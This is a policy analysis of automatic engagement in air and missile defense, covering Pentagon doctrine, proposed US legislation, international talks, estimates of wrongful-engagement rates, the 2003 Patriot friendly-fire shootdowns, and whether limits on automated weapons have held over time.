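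Other policies point toward more automation. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The unpublished document describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, and that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems.

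A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That statement can be true even though Phalanx has an automatic mode, because the gun follows fixed rules that aren't AI in the modern sense. The statement would no longer be true if the future described in the doctrine came about.

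ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an order signed on September 28 aims to shorten reviews of counter-drone weapons by giving lawyers ten days to review a weapon once they have the information they need. When tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues. The department stated that the order doesn't change the rules on operational use, so it doesn't enlarge the local-defense exception.

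The order could still affect how well officials check a weapon before sending it to a new place. Once a system has passed a safety review for a particular use, the services can't require another unless a material change adds to the risk. A gun tested at a desert base might then go to a base beside an airport without a new review, unless officials treat the airliners as a material change.

Officials also have a reason to decide quickly. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the order, dated November 5, directs officials to record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction". Hegseth wrote that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". Recording the risk of waiting is sensible, since a base without a working defense can lose people. But officials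 must now explain a refusal in writing, while the earlier order calls for commanders to weigh the risk of using the weapon but doesn't require the same report for each approval.

### What Congress has proposed

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act) on June 8, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so a president could no longer change those parts with a memorandum.

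The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, prioritize or engage targets. It takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law, and whether a gun with three fixed tests uses AI would depend on that definition.

Each system could engage only designated targets and would have to complete its engagements within a designated time and area. It could not widen these limits without explicit human authorization. For example, software that estimated that a threat was growing could not extend its firing zone from one city to the next without that authorization. A designated commander would also have to review any major expansion.

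The bill makes the highest-ranking officer in the system's chain of command accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements". "Class" suggests that the officer could authorize many shots in advance, so the bill doesn't clearly require a human in the loop. In a nationwide defense, this officer could be a general far from the weapon's controls, which fits poorly with the counter-drone task force's wish to let the person at the weapon decide.

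Section 4(e) of the bill copies most of the 2023 exception, including networked defense and uncrewed vehicles. These systems would be exempt from the senior review but not from the limits on time, area and targets. But local defense of bases and crewed platforms would lose its exemption if the engagement zone includes "densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure". Reviewers would then have to certify that the system can tell military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings.

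Under this rule, the 20 bases around a city would probably all need the review, as would a single gun at a base in the middle of town, but a gun in the desert would not. The rule is a better test of risk than distance from the base because it depends on who could be hit.

The bill's definitions, however, don't specify what counts as densely populated. The change also doesn't apply to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or to non-lethal weapons used against equipment, so a microwave weapon used over a densely populated city could remain exempt.

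Two other provisions of the bill would tighten current policy. A semi-autonomous weapon would be exempt only if it lacked the capability to act autonomously, so instructions to the crew would no longer be enough. The bill would also restore the safeguard for lost communications and apply it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. An interceptor satellite that lost contact with the ground could not choose a missile to attack by itself. The Pentagon could object that an enemy could disable the defense just by jamming the link.

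ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. ARI argues that without at least a few seconds to think, an operator only rubber-stamps what the computer recommends.

Five seconds is short enough for many air defenses. At that pace, two operators could handle all 100 drones in the swarm example, and a ship's crew could usually decide whether to engage a single supersonic missile. The rule would be impractical for a gun that first detects a jet drone one kilometer away, about six seconds before it arrives.

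If ARI's exclusion covers whole categories of defensive systems, it is broader than the timing requires. Midcourse defense against an ICBM could qualify as time-critical even though it leaves a commander eight minutes or more. Congress could instead exclude only engagements in which the system detected the threat too late for a person to take five seconds to decide. This would keep the human decision in defenses with good early warning and still let a ship surprised at close range fire automatically.

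Section 917 of the Senate committee's version of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 would authorize a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line and authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The provision is only in the Senate version, but Hegseth has already ordered planning for a similar command by October 1, 2027. If the command both promoted and tested autonomous weapons, Congress would have to make sure that someone outside the command could still reject one.

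### The talks in Geneva and the Red Cross

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. Many countries want a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia have resisted one. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments.

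A 2025 working draft from the talks describes an autonomous weapon, much as the Pentagon does, as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. That description fits a ship's gun as well as a future robot. The draft would have states limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operations, but it doesn't set a maximum for any of them.

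States have also disagreed about the word "lethal" in the name of the talks. If an agreement covers only weapons meant to kill people, a government could claim that it doesn't cover a defense against missiles and drones. The agreement would then not apply to such a defense even if it shot down an airliner by mistake.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended rules for autonomous weapons, with no exemption for air defense. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. For all others it recommended four kinds of limits: on targets, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature; on duration, area and scale; on situations, such as allowing use only where civilians are absent; and on human-machine interaction, so that people can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

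A ship's gun at sea can satisfy all four of the Red Cross's example limits. A city-wide network violates the one about civilians as soon as it is switched on, even if every target is a military drone. An orbital interceptor aims at a plainly military object, but the area where it might fire circles the globe. The Red Cross position, which is only a recommendation, is therefore the hardest to reconcile with homeland defense.

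### How large is local?

A single maximum distance would be hard to write into any of these rules. A limit of 2 kilometers would suit a Phalanx but rule out most missile defenses, while a limit of 200 kilometers would allow a Patriot battery to fire automatically over several cities. Automatic fire at the same distance is also riskier beside an airport than over an empty ocean.

The Pentagon could instead approve each automatic mode for a named area and record the civilian traffic and number of people in it. The HALO Act comes closest to this with its designated area, but the commander could designate an area of any size, even the airspace of the entire contiguous United States, about eight million square kilometers.

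## Do the safeguards of point defense work over a whole country?

If no rule limits the size of the area where a system may fire automatically, the limit has to be based on the risk. Six conditions made automatic fire tolerable on a ship or at a base, but some of them hold better than others over larger areas.

| Condition | Region at war | Country's airspace in peacetime | Interceptors in orbit |
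|---|---|---|---|
| The defended volume is small | No, but commanders can close the airspace | No | No |
| The targets are objects | Yes, but aircraft carry people | Yes, but aircraft carry people | Yes, but some rockets carry crews |
| Path and speed reveal an attack | For ballistic missiles | For ballistic missiles | In midcourse, but not in boost |
| Automatic fire is on for short periods | Often possible | Only if the country accepts the risk of surprise | Only if the country accepts the risk of surprise |
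| Operators are at the weapon | Usually | Not if one center controls many sites | No |
| A wrong shot does limited harm | Not if it hits an aircraft | No | No |

### How many wrong shots to expect

A small volume is safer mainly because few harmless objects enter it. The effect of a larger one is easy to estimate:

*expected wrongful engagements = harmless tracks × chance of error per track*

Suppose that, for each harmless object its radar follows, an automatic system has a one-in-a-million chance of mistaking the object for a threat and firing. On a ship whose radar follows 500 harmless objects per deployment, the system would wrongly fire about once in 2,000 deployments. A country with 40,000 flights a day has 14.6 million a year, so the same system would wrongly fire on about 15 flights a year.

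The 40,000 flights are an assumed round number on the scale of US air traffic. The calculation also assumes that automatic fire is on all year, that every flight passes within range of a weapon, and that errors are independent. It leaves out hobby drones, balloons and birds, which would add tracks.

The system would shoot down its first airliner after 25 days on average, and officials would then switch it off rather than let the count reach 15. To keep the chance of shooting one down below 1 percent a year, the error rate would have to be below about one in 1.5 billion flights.

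Nobody could confirm such a low rate by testing. If a system makes no errors in *N* trials, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 3/*N*. They could run the software on ordinary air traffic with the weapons disconnected and count how often it would have fired. Seventy-five days without an error would show with that confidence that the rate is below one in a million, but the same test for one in 1.5 billion would take 300 years. Ordinary traffic also wouldn't include the jamming and confusion of a real attack.

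The 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, allows a rough check on the assumed rate. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot fire units. That is about one shootdown for every 20,000 flights. If every unit had tracked every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for an error, and the rate would be a little under one in a million. The real rate per track lies somewhere between these two figures.

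At the wartime rate of one error per 20,000 flights, the national example would produce about 700 wrongful engagements a year. Airliners on published routes are easier to recognize than combat jets returning from a raid, so that rate doesn't apply directly to them, but assuming one error per million flights is still not pessimistic.

When real attacks are rare, even a rare error can account for a large share of the shots. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units made 11 engagements in that war, two of them (18 percent) against friendly aircraft. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, studied the shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory. In the national example, if ten real missiles arrived in a year with 15 wrongful engagements, most of the targets would be harmless.

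### What limits on automatic fire would let through

Supporters of automatic engagement can reply that a country could limit it to certain speeds, altitudes, zones or states of alert. The table applies such limits to the 14.6 million flights and keeps the error rate at one in a million. The assumptions are that one flight in 1,000 is a very fast military jet, that one in 10,000 goes above 20 kilometers, and that the closed zones would normally hold 1 percent of traffic.

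| Automatic fire only | Harmless tracks a year | Expected wrong shots a year | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 14.6 million | 15 | Nothing by rule |
| At objects above 1,500 km/h | 14,600 | 0.015 | Drones, subsonic cruise missiles, hijacked airliners |
| Above 20 km altitude | 1,460 | 0.0015 | Drones, cruise missiles and nearly all aircraft |
| In certain zones | 146,000 | 0.15 | Attacks outside the zones |
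| During ten days of alert | 400,000 | 0.4 | Surprise attacks |
| In those zones, during the alert | 4,000 | 0.004 | Surprise attacks and attacks outside the zones |

The risk in the last row is within a factor of ten of the ship's. A national defense could therefore bring the risk close to the ship's level, but only by leaving most of the territory uncovered and not operating for most of the year.

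Limiting automatic fire to fast targets works well against ballistic missiles and matches how the US Army already operates. According to Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future*, the rules of engagement let crews respond rapidly to ballistic missiles but differ for slower aircraft and cruise missiles. However, a speed limit excludes the drones that create much of the pressure for automatic fire. Limiting fire to low altitudes wouldn't solve that problem, because every airliner flies low when it takes off and lands. The defense would have to exempt the approaches to airports, and drones could then fly through them.

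Airspace zones protect civilians only if someone closes them and pilots stay out. Missile crews shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020, two of the cases in *Meaning-less Human Control*. Both airliners were in airspace open to civil flights.

During an alert, the government could reduce the risk further by grounding civil aircraft, as it did in September 2001. The hours before the last plane landed would be the most dangerous, since thousands of aircraft would be leaving their usual routes at once.

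The table is too favorable because it keeps the error rate constant, even though the objects left after each limit are the ones that look most like attackers. If the system mistook one fast jet in 10,000 for a missile, the speed limit would leave 1.5 wrongful engagements a year instead of 0.015. The limits also apply to the track in the computer, which may be wrong. In one of the 2003 accidents, a Patriot battery fired at a ballistic missile that didn't exist and hit a Navy jet, and a speed limit would not have prevented it.

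### Why height matters more than area

An object's path and speed are good evidence that it is attacking a ship. In the defense of a larger area, the strength of this evidence depends more on what else flies there than on the area's size.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the logic of its automatic mode came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, a defense against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was nearly autonomous once a person had given it permission to start. Hawley thinks that was reasonable, because Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space during a nuclear war.

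Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where objects are harder to classify. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle", meaning it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode at all. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles.

This condition can therefore hold in midcourse even though the defense covers a continent. An object in space on an arc from North Korea to Chicago is almost certainly part of an attack, even if it is a decoy, but an aircraft descending toward a city may not be.

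The rule that automatic weapons may fire only at objects, not people, depends on the same classification. It protects people on an airliner only if the system doesn't mistake the airliner for a missile.

### Leaving the system on

Faults that do little harm in an hour can become serious if a system runs for days. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, traced the failure to a software problem in the weapons control computer that made the tracking error grow the longer the computer ran (quoted in The Register, 2004). A Scud covers about 1,700 meters per second, so a timing error of a third of a second puts it more than 500 meters from where the radar expects it.

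That fault caused a missed intercept, but a similar drift could make a harmless aircraft appear to be somewhere else. Operators can clear some of these faults by restarting the computer, as long as another site covers its area during the restart. Undiscovered faults also have more time to build up in a system that has to stay ready all year.

Long watches also make it hard for people to stay alert. After the 2003 accidents, the general in charge of the Army's air defense center asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are very poor at watching a machine that almost always works and then intervening when it fails.

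### What the Patriot crews could and couldn't stop

Patriot is the best real-world test of supervised automation over a region. Its crews in Iraq were in the field with their weapons and could stop a shot, yet two shots at friendly aircraft killed three airmen.

On March 22, 2003, a crew watching for ballistic missiles received a warning that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at it. The object was a British Tornado jet. The crew sent an electronic query and got no reply. It had less than ten seconds to decide, according to Hawley, and fired in self-defense.

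Caplin (2004), then a British defense minister, told Parliament that the factors contributing to the shootdown included the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, Patriot's wide criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile, and rules of engagement that were not robust enough. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment had probably lost power while appearing to the crew to work normally.

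The same article describes the battery as in "autonomous mode", which seems to mean it was working without its communications links, not that it fired by itself. The crew launched the missile, so the Tornado case is better evidence about people trusting a computer's classification than about automatic fire.

The loss of the Navy F/A-18 less than two weeks later did involve automatic fire, as Hawley describes:

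1. After the first accident, commanders had crews put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.
2. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile.
3. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare for a possible shot.
4. The batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system fired.
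5. The interceptor turned on its own seeker near the predicted position, found no ballistic missile there and homed in on the F/A-18.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he didn't abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought that was unfair because he and his crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board identified three main weaknesses. The identification equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Navy ships and radar aircraft did not share their data well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating method was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. The board noted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. In Iraq, however, Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles among those 41,000 friendly flights. It engaged all nine, and none caused damage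 or deaths.

Hawley traced the accidents to earlier failures by the Army and Patriot's developers. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. Developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could, and training concentrated on drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years focusing on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to follow aircraft had atrophied.

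Operators at the weapon are only a partial safeguard. A crew beside a launcher can cut its power if the software runs out of control, but has no reason to do so if a false track looks real. Hawley considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Operators at a national center would have the same problem, and they also couldn't reach the launcher to cut its power.

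### What changed after 2003

The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. He reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

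The Army also revised the software and planned a coordination center at each battalion, modeled on the combat center of an Aegis ship, so that two people in a van would no longer make the decision by themselves. It taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But when the Army tested the new software after a training period that ended in 2006, Hawley's team again saw friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short, that crews moved to other jobs before they became expert, and that similar errors occurred in tests that departed from the script.

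Hawley thinks automation is clearly necessary against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles, where operators who interfere too much could make the defense fail. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system. Crews defending a whole country would have trouble following that advice, because they might never face a real attack before the decisive one.

Requiring people to decide whether to fire doesn't prevent this kind of accident either. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet that was returning to its carrier. The Navy's investigation found that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*).

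### Were the jets over Kuwait lost to automatic fire?

On March 2, 2026, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses", a phrase that could suggest a ground-based missile system like Patriot.

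The evidence now points to a pilot. A day later, sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*) that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the fighter may have launched several missiles while responding to activity that possibly included Iranian drones. According to Binnie, Iranian pilots claimed on state television in June that their own raid had caused the confusion, but they had an interest in taking credit.

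Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that researchers at the US Congress count the three jets as friendly-fire losses. No published inquiry explains what happened. Nothing in the public record suggests that an automatic mode was involved, so the incident shouldn't count as evidence against automatic engagement.

The day before the jets went down, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar never detected the drone, according to an Army review described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Automatic fire could not have helped. But the deaths explain why crews in Kuwait were nervous the next morning, and why commanders also have to count the threats that a cautious defense would let through.

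### Can rules written beforehand keep people in control?

Some experts think human control should come mainly from the system's design and from rules that people write in advance. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* applies this view to Golden Dome and argues that at machine speed, governance is "whatever was specified before the crisis". If so, the engineering choices made in 2026 would determine how much control people have in 2035.

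The article calls for three kinds of record so that people can examine each decision afterward:

- what the system detected and how confident it was
- which options it considered and how it scored them
- which version of the software was running

It also calls for a named official who has the authority to override the system and who answers for its decisions. Stumborg and colleagues offer a way to put such demands into contracts. They collected 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems, such as who is legally accountable at each moment, and worded them so that the Pentagon can turn each into a requirement that engineers can test.

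This approach has advantages. People who write rules in peacetime have months to consult lawyers, pilots and air traffic controllers, while an operator may have ten seconds to decide. Records would also have helped in 2003, when the Defense Science Board often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

But rules written beforehand can fail in situations that nobody foresaw, as they did in the 2003 accidents. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules of engagement. Keeping the launchers on standby was a new safety rule, meant to give commanders a second look. The people who wrote it apparently didn't foresee that ordering the launchers to get ready would cause them to fire.

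The usual solution is to have the system hold fire when a situation doesn't fit its rules, but this works only if the software can detect the mismatch. The false missile track met the criteria for a ballistic missile, so the software had no basis for classifying it as unusual.

Engineers can reduce this problem by collecting records before anyone turns on automatic fire. A national defense could run for a year with its weapons disconnected and log every airliner it would have shot down. With 14.6 million flights, even an error rate of one in a million would produce about 15 cases to study. A similar trial of orbital interceptors would produce much less evidence, because few rockets are launched each year.

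### A space launch that looks like an attack

For an orbital defense, the harmless tracks include the world's 200 or more space launches a year. These launches are far rarer than airline flights but much easier to mistake for an attack.

A defense that relies on a list of announced launches could fire at a peaceful rocket, including one carrying astronauts, if the launch is missing from the list or doesn't match its entry because of a delay. If that happened with one launch in 1,000, and automatic fire were on all year and covered every launch site, the defense would fire at a peaceful rocket about once every five years. Keeping the risk below 1 percent a year would require an error rate of one in 20,000 launches.

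Limiting automatic fire to launches from North Korea would eliminate nearly all of these cases, but it would also remove any protection from Russian or Chinese missiles. Automatic fire at launches from Russia or China is the most dangerous, because those countries could respond to the loss of a rocket with nuclear weapons.

The interception could also look like an attack. An interceptor that dives toward a rising missile may have to fire its engine above another country's territory, and that country's satellites could detect the flame. Its officers would have minutes to judge whether the United States was defending itself or striking first, and an American president who called to explain might not yet know why the system had fired. The Space Review article warns that when a network cues its weapons automatically, an adversary has to infer American intentions from a process that even Americans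 may find hard to reconstruct.

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts a false alarm that came close to causing disaster in 1983. On September 1, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the Soviet Union feared retaliation. On September 26, its new warning satellites signaled that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

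Petrov was trying to prevent a mistaken nuclear retaliation, which is far worse than a mistaken interception. If an automatic defense had received the same false alarm, its interceptors would have flown toward empty space. But an opponent who already expected an attack might have seen dozens of American rockets fire in orbit without warning.

### One fault at every site

The estimate of 15 wrongful engagements treats errors as independent, which they may not be if every site runs the same software.

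Suppose a country has 100 sites, and each fires at a harmless aircraft once in 100 years on average. If the errors are independent, about one site a year makes one, and officials can then turn off the other 99 and find the cause. If a single shared fault causes all the errors, the average is still one a year, but the country may go decades without an error and then have 100 within minutes.

A long record without accidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a network than for separate weapons. Eighteen countries operate Patriot, according to CSIS's *Patriot*, and any that use the same version of its software could also share the same error. Parnas's warning about untestable software applies even more strongly to such a network.

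Engineers can install new software at a few sites first, so that an error doesn't reach the whole country at once. They could also require two separately written programs to agree before a weapon fires, although this wouldn't help if both received the same false track.

The simplest protection is a cap on automatic shots. For example, the network could fire five times and then stop until a person had checked what it was shooting at. A fault that might have caused 100 wrongful shots would then cause only five. The cap would also stop the defense after five shots in a real saturation attack, when automatic fire is most useful. A commander could raise the cap during an alert, but a shared fault could then do more harm before anyone stepped in.

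## Has automation in air defense spread beyond its first limits?

Closed zones, speed limits and caps on automatic shots protect people only as long as commanders leave them in place. Some automatic air defense weapons entered service more than 40 years ago, so their history gives some idea of whether such limits last.

Sales alone don't count as spread. By 2017 manufacturers had built more than 850 Phalanx guns for over twenty countries, according to *Meaning-less Human Control*, but a gun that does the same job on more ships is still within its first limits. Five measures make the question easier to check:

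1. *Defended area.* Does the automatic mode protect a larger area than it did at first?
2. *Kinds of target.* Does it fire at new kinds of object, or at people?
3. *Length of activation.* Do crews leave it on for longer?
4. *Human role.* Do people approve fewer shots, or lose the ability to stop them?
5. *Use outside defense.* Does anyone use it to attack?

The comparison starts from each weapon's first use in service, and only the automatic mode counts. If a ship gets a longer-range missile but an officer still approves every launch, automatic engagement hasn't spread. It also matters whether crews use the mode, and a sales brochure can show only that a gun is able to fire by itself.

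### Four weapons

The US Navy wanted the Phalanx gun to defend ships against low-flying anti-ship missiles, which had sunk an Israeli destroyer in 1967. It entered service in 1980. In the mid-2000s the US Army took a land version to Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at its bases.

The land version still defends a small area, but shells that miss could fall on houses around the base instead of into the sea. It therefore fires rounds that destroy themselves in the air. British military doctrine describes the automatic mode as firing these rounds at incoming rockets within "very limited parameters".

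The list of targets also grew to include rockets and mortar rounds on land and small boats at sea. Boats carry people, but it is unclear from the general descriptions whether the automatic mode or an operator selects the boats as targets.

Britain's account of the human role in firing Phalanx is ambiguous. In 2014 Lord Astor, answering for the Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that Phalanx was among the few weapons that acquire targets without a person, but that a human still had to authorize the release of weapons. He may have meant that a person must approve every shot, in which case British crews keep more control than the gun's design requires, or only that someone must switch on the automatic mode.

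Russia's AK-630M-2, an upgraded ship's gun similar to the Phalanx, comes closest to moving from defense to attack. The state arms exporter advertises it as able to hit troops and firing positions on the shore, but that doesn't establish that the gun would choose such targets by itself.

Aegis has grown the most of the four. The Navy began developing it in the 1970s, and in 2005 it gained the ability to shoot down ballistic missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* infers that this probably required more automation, because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for a person to direct each step. SIPRI's evidence that crews reserve the full automatic mode for self-defense dates from 2005, the year of the upgrade, so it can't show whether crews still observed that limit afterward.

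Iron Dome protected towns and cities from the start, so its use had less room to expand. Israel built it to intercept rockets and later also used it against drones. It is unclear how much its crews decide. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote of Iron Dome and the Phalanx together that human involvement, if there was any, meant accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds.

The Super aEgis II is a South Korean sentry gun, not an air defense weapon, but it is a test of whether automatic engagement will extend from objects to people. Its designers made it able to fire at people without human approval, but according to the manufacturer, every customer has chosen to require that approval.

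That record relies on the company's own account. Public accounts also disagree about an older Samsung gun, the SGR-A1, which South Korea tried on its border with the North. Some describe an automatic firing mode, while the manufacturer has denied that the gun can fire by itself. Outsiders would need the border units' standing orders to check how soldiers use either gun.

| Measure | Phalanx | Aegis | Iron Dome | Super aEgis II |
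|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended area | One ship, later also one base | Larger since 2005, but the automatic mode reportedly covered only self-defense | Towns and cities from the start | A stretch of ground, no known change |
| Kinds of target | Anti-ship missiles, later rockets, mortar rounds and small boats | Aircraft and cruise missiles, later ballistic missiles | Rockets, later drones | People from the start |
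| Length of activation | No public record | No public record | No public record | Automatic mode reportedly unused |
| Human role | On the loop, with British practice unclear | Crew chooses the mode, no known change | Unclear | Stricter than the design |
| Use outside defense | No known case | No known case in automatic mode | No known case | No known case |

Three of the weapons gained new kinds of target, and none is known to have attacked anyone in automatic mode outside a defensive task. The empty row on length of activation is the most serious gap, because a navy could follow every written rule and still go from keeping its guns in automatic mode for minutes to keeping them there for days.

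### Did a smaller human role become normal?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that the important change is in what people consider acceptable. They call this a norm, a shared understanding of appropriate behavior that nobody has to write down.

They argue that faster aircraft and missiles led designers to automate one task after another. Operators went from actively controlling the weapon to watching it, a role that is both minimal and "impossibly complex". Each change was too small to prompt public debate. By the time diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, decades of practice had set a low standard for human control.

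Bode and Hendrik Huelss developed the underlying idea in 2018. An E-International Relations article that builds on their work is more about how practices that compromise human control "become accepted" than about whether autonomy is new. Air defense is a good place to look for this because the talks in Geneva have mostly been about future weapons. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts urged Britain to acknowledge that weapons with automated functions are already widely used and to learn from them.

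To test the argument, Bode and Watts cataloged 28 systems that at least 60 countries have operated: 11 close-in weapons, 11 area defenses and six defenses against ballistic missiles. They recorded each system's upgrades and automated functions and, where they could, how fast it responds in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once. They then examined accidents involving four systems, including the loss of three airliners.

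Five of the close-in weapons reportedly respond within about six seconds. That leaves an operator little chance to question a target, so the catalog supports the claim that human control is weak once such a weapon is in automatic mode.

The evidence gives less support to the claim that control declined. A six-second response today doesn't show that operators had longer in 1980. In the history Bode and Watts tell, the clearest decline happened earlier. Navy gunners in the Second World War still followed enemy aircraft by hand, even when a new gunsight corrected their aim, whereas the Phalanx could do the whole job by itself. So for this kind of gun, the largest transfer of work from people to machines was complete before its "first limits" existed.

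Upgrades can also help the operator. The maker of the Crotale, a French short-range system, says an infrared camera now lets crews see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

Bode and Watts acknowledge the limits of their sources. Many come from manufacturers, which have reasons to exaggerate and rarely publish failed tests. Companies also mean different things by "autonomous". Most importantly, the rules of engagement are mostly secret, so it is often unclear whether crews use a system's automatic mode. The accidents show how supervision can fail, but not how often, because Bode and Watts chose only cases where something had gone wrong.

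An unspoken norm is also hard to disprove, because both officials' defense of automatic weapons and their silence can count as evidence for it. Decisions would be better evidence, such as a government approving a new weapon because it already accepts an old one. The Pentagon's local-defense exception comes close to this and has grown wider, but officials published it, so that acceptance, at least, wasn't unspoken.

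Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that a person who must approve each shot may still contribute little, because people tend to trust a computer's output over their own judgment, especially under stress. The human role could then shrink for years without any change in the rules or the switches, and this would be hard to detect with the five measures. Researchers could look for it by counting how often operators reject the computer's recommendations and how often those rejections are correct.

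### The case for stability

Scharre and Horowitz read the same history differently. By 2015, many countries had supervised automatic defenses, but they still used them only to protect ships, bases and vehicles, and only against objects. If automatic defense led easily to automatic attack, decades of use in so many countries should have produced more unsupervised weapons like the Harpy.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons have also accepted these limits. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch, judged that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control. It cited their tight settings, their relatively controlled surroundings, their use against munitions, and an operator's ability to override them. Bode and Watts take this to mean that even critics overlook the problem. It could equally mean that the critics checked the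 limits and found them adequate.

Even a long record without a case would give only limited reassurance. Suppose 30 countries used such weapons for 30 years and none used the automatic mode to attack. As a rough calculation, those 900 country-years without a case would give 95 percent confidence that the annual chance per country is below one in 300. A chance just below that would still produce about one case a decade across the 30 countries. The real evidence is weaker because governments could hide a case and allies copy one another's rules.

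For most of those decades, armed forces also had little reason to go further, because few enemies could send hundreds of drones at once. The war in Ukraine is a harder test of those limits, and the evidence so far is mixed. The turrets around Kyiv fire without a direct human decision, but only at drones and within about a kilometer, which is close to the old pattern. Bode also cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used attack drones that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight.

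Those attack drones are used outside defense, but that doesn't mean their automation came from air defense. A person may have chosen the target before the last stage began, and jamming is a separate reason to have an attack drone finish the flight without a pilot.

Automation has also gone backward at times. Commanders restricted Patriot's crews after the accidents of 2003, and the sentry gun's buyers refused its automatic mode. Neither case fits a theory that each step makes the next inevitable.

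### Precedent, software, crews and rivals

If limits do loosen, several things could cause it, and the evidence for them is uneven.

People cite old weapons as precedents when they argue for automation. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, argued that AI was the only answer to today's speeds and said that many US weapons had already contained it 15 or 20 years earlier. ARI makes a similar point with Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. But no public record of a weapons program shows that such an argument decided the outcome, and officials who approve a weapon may cite a precedent for a decision they made for other reasons.

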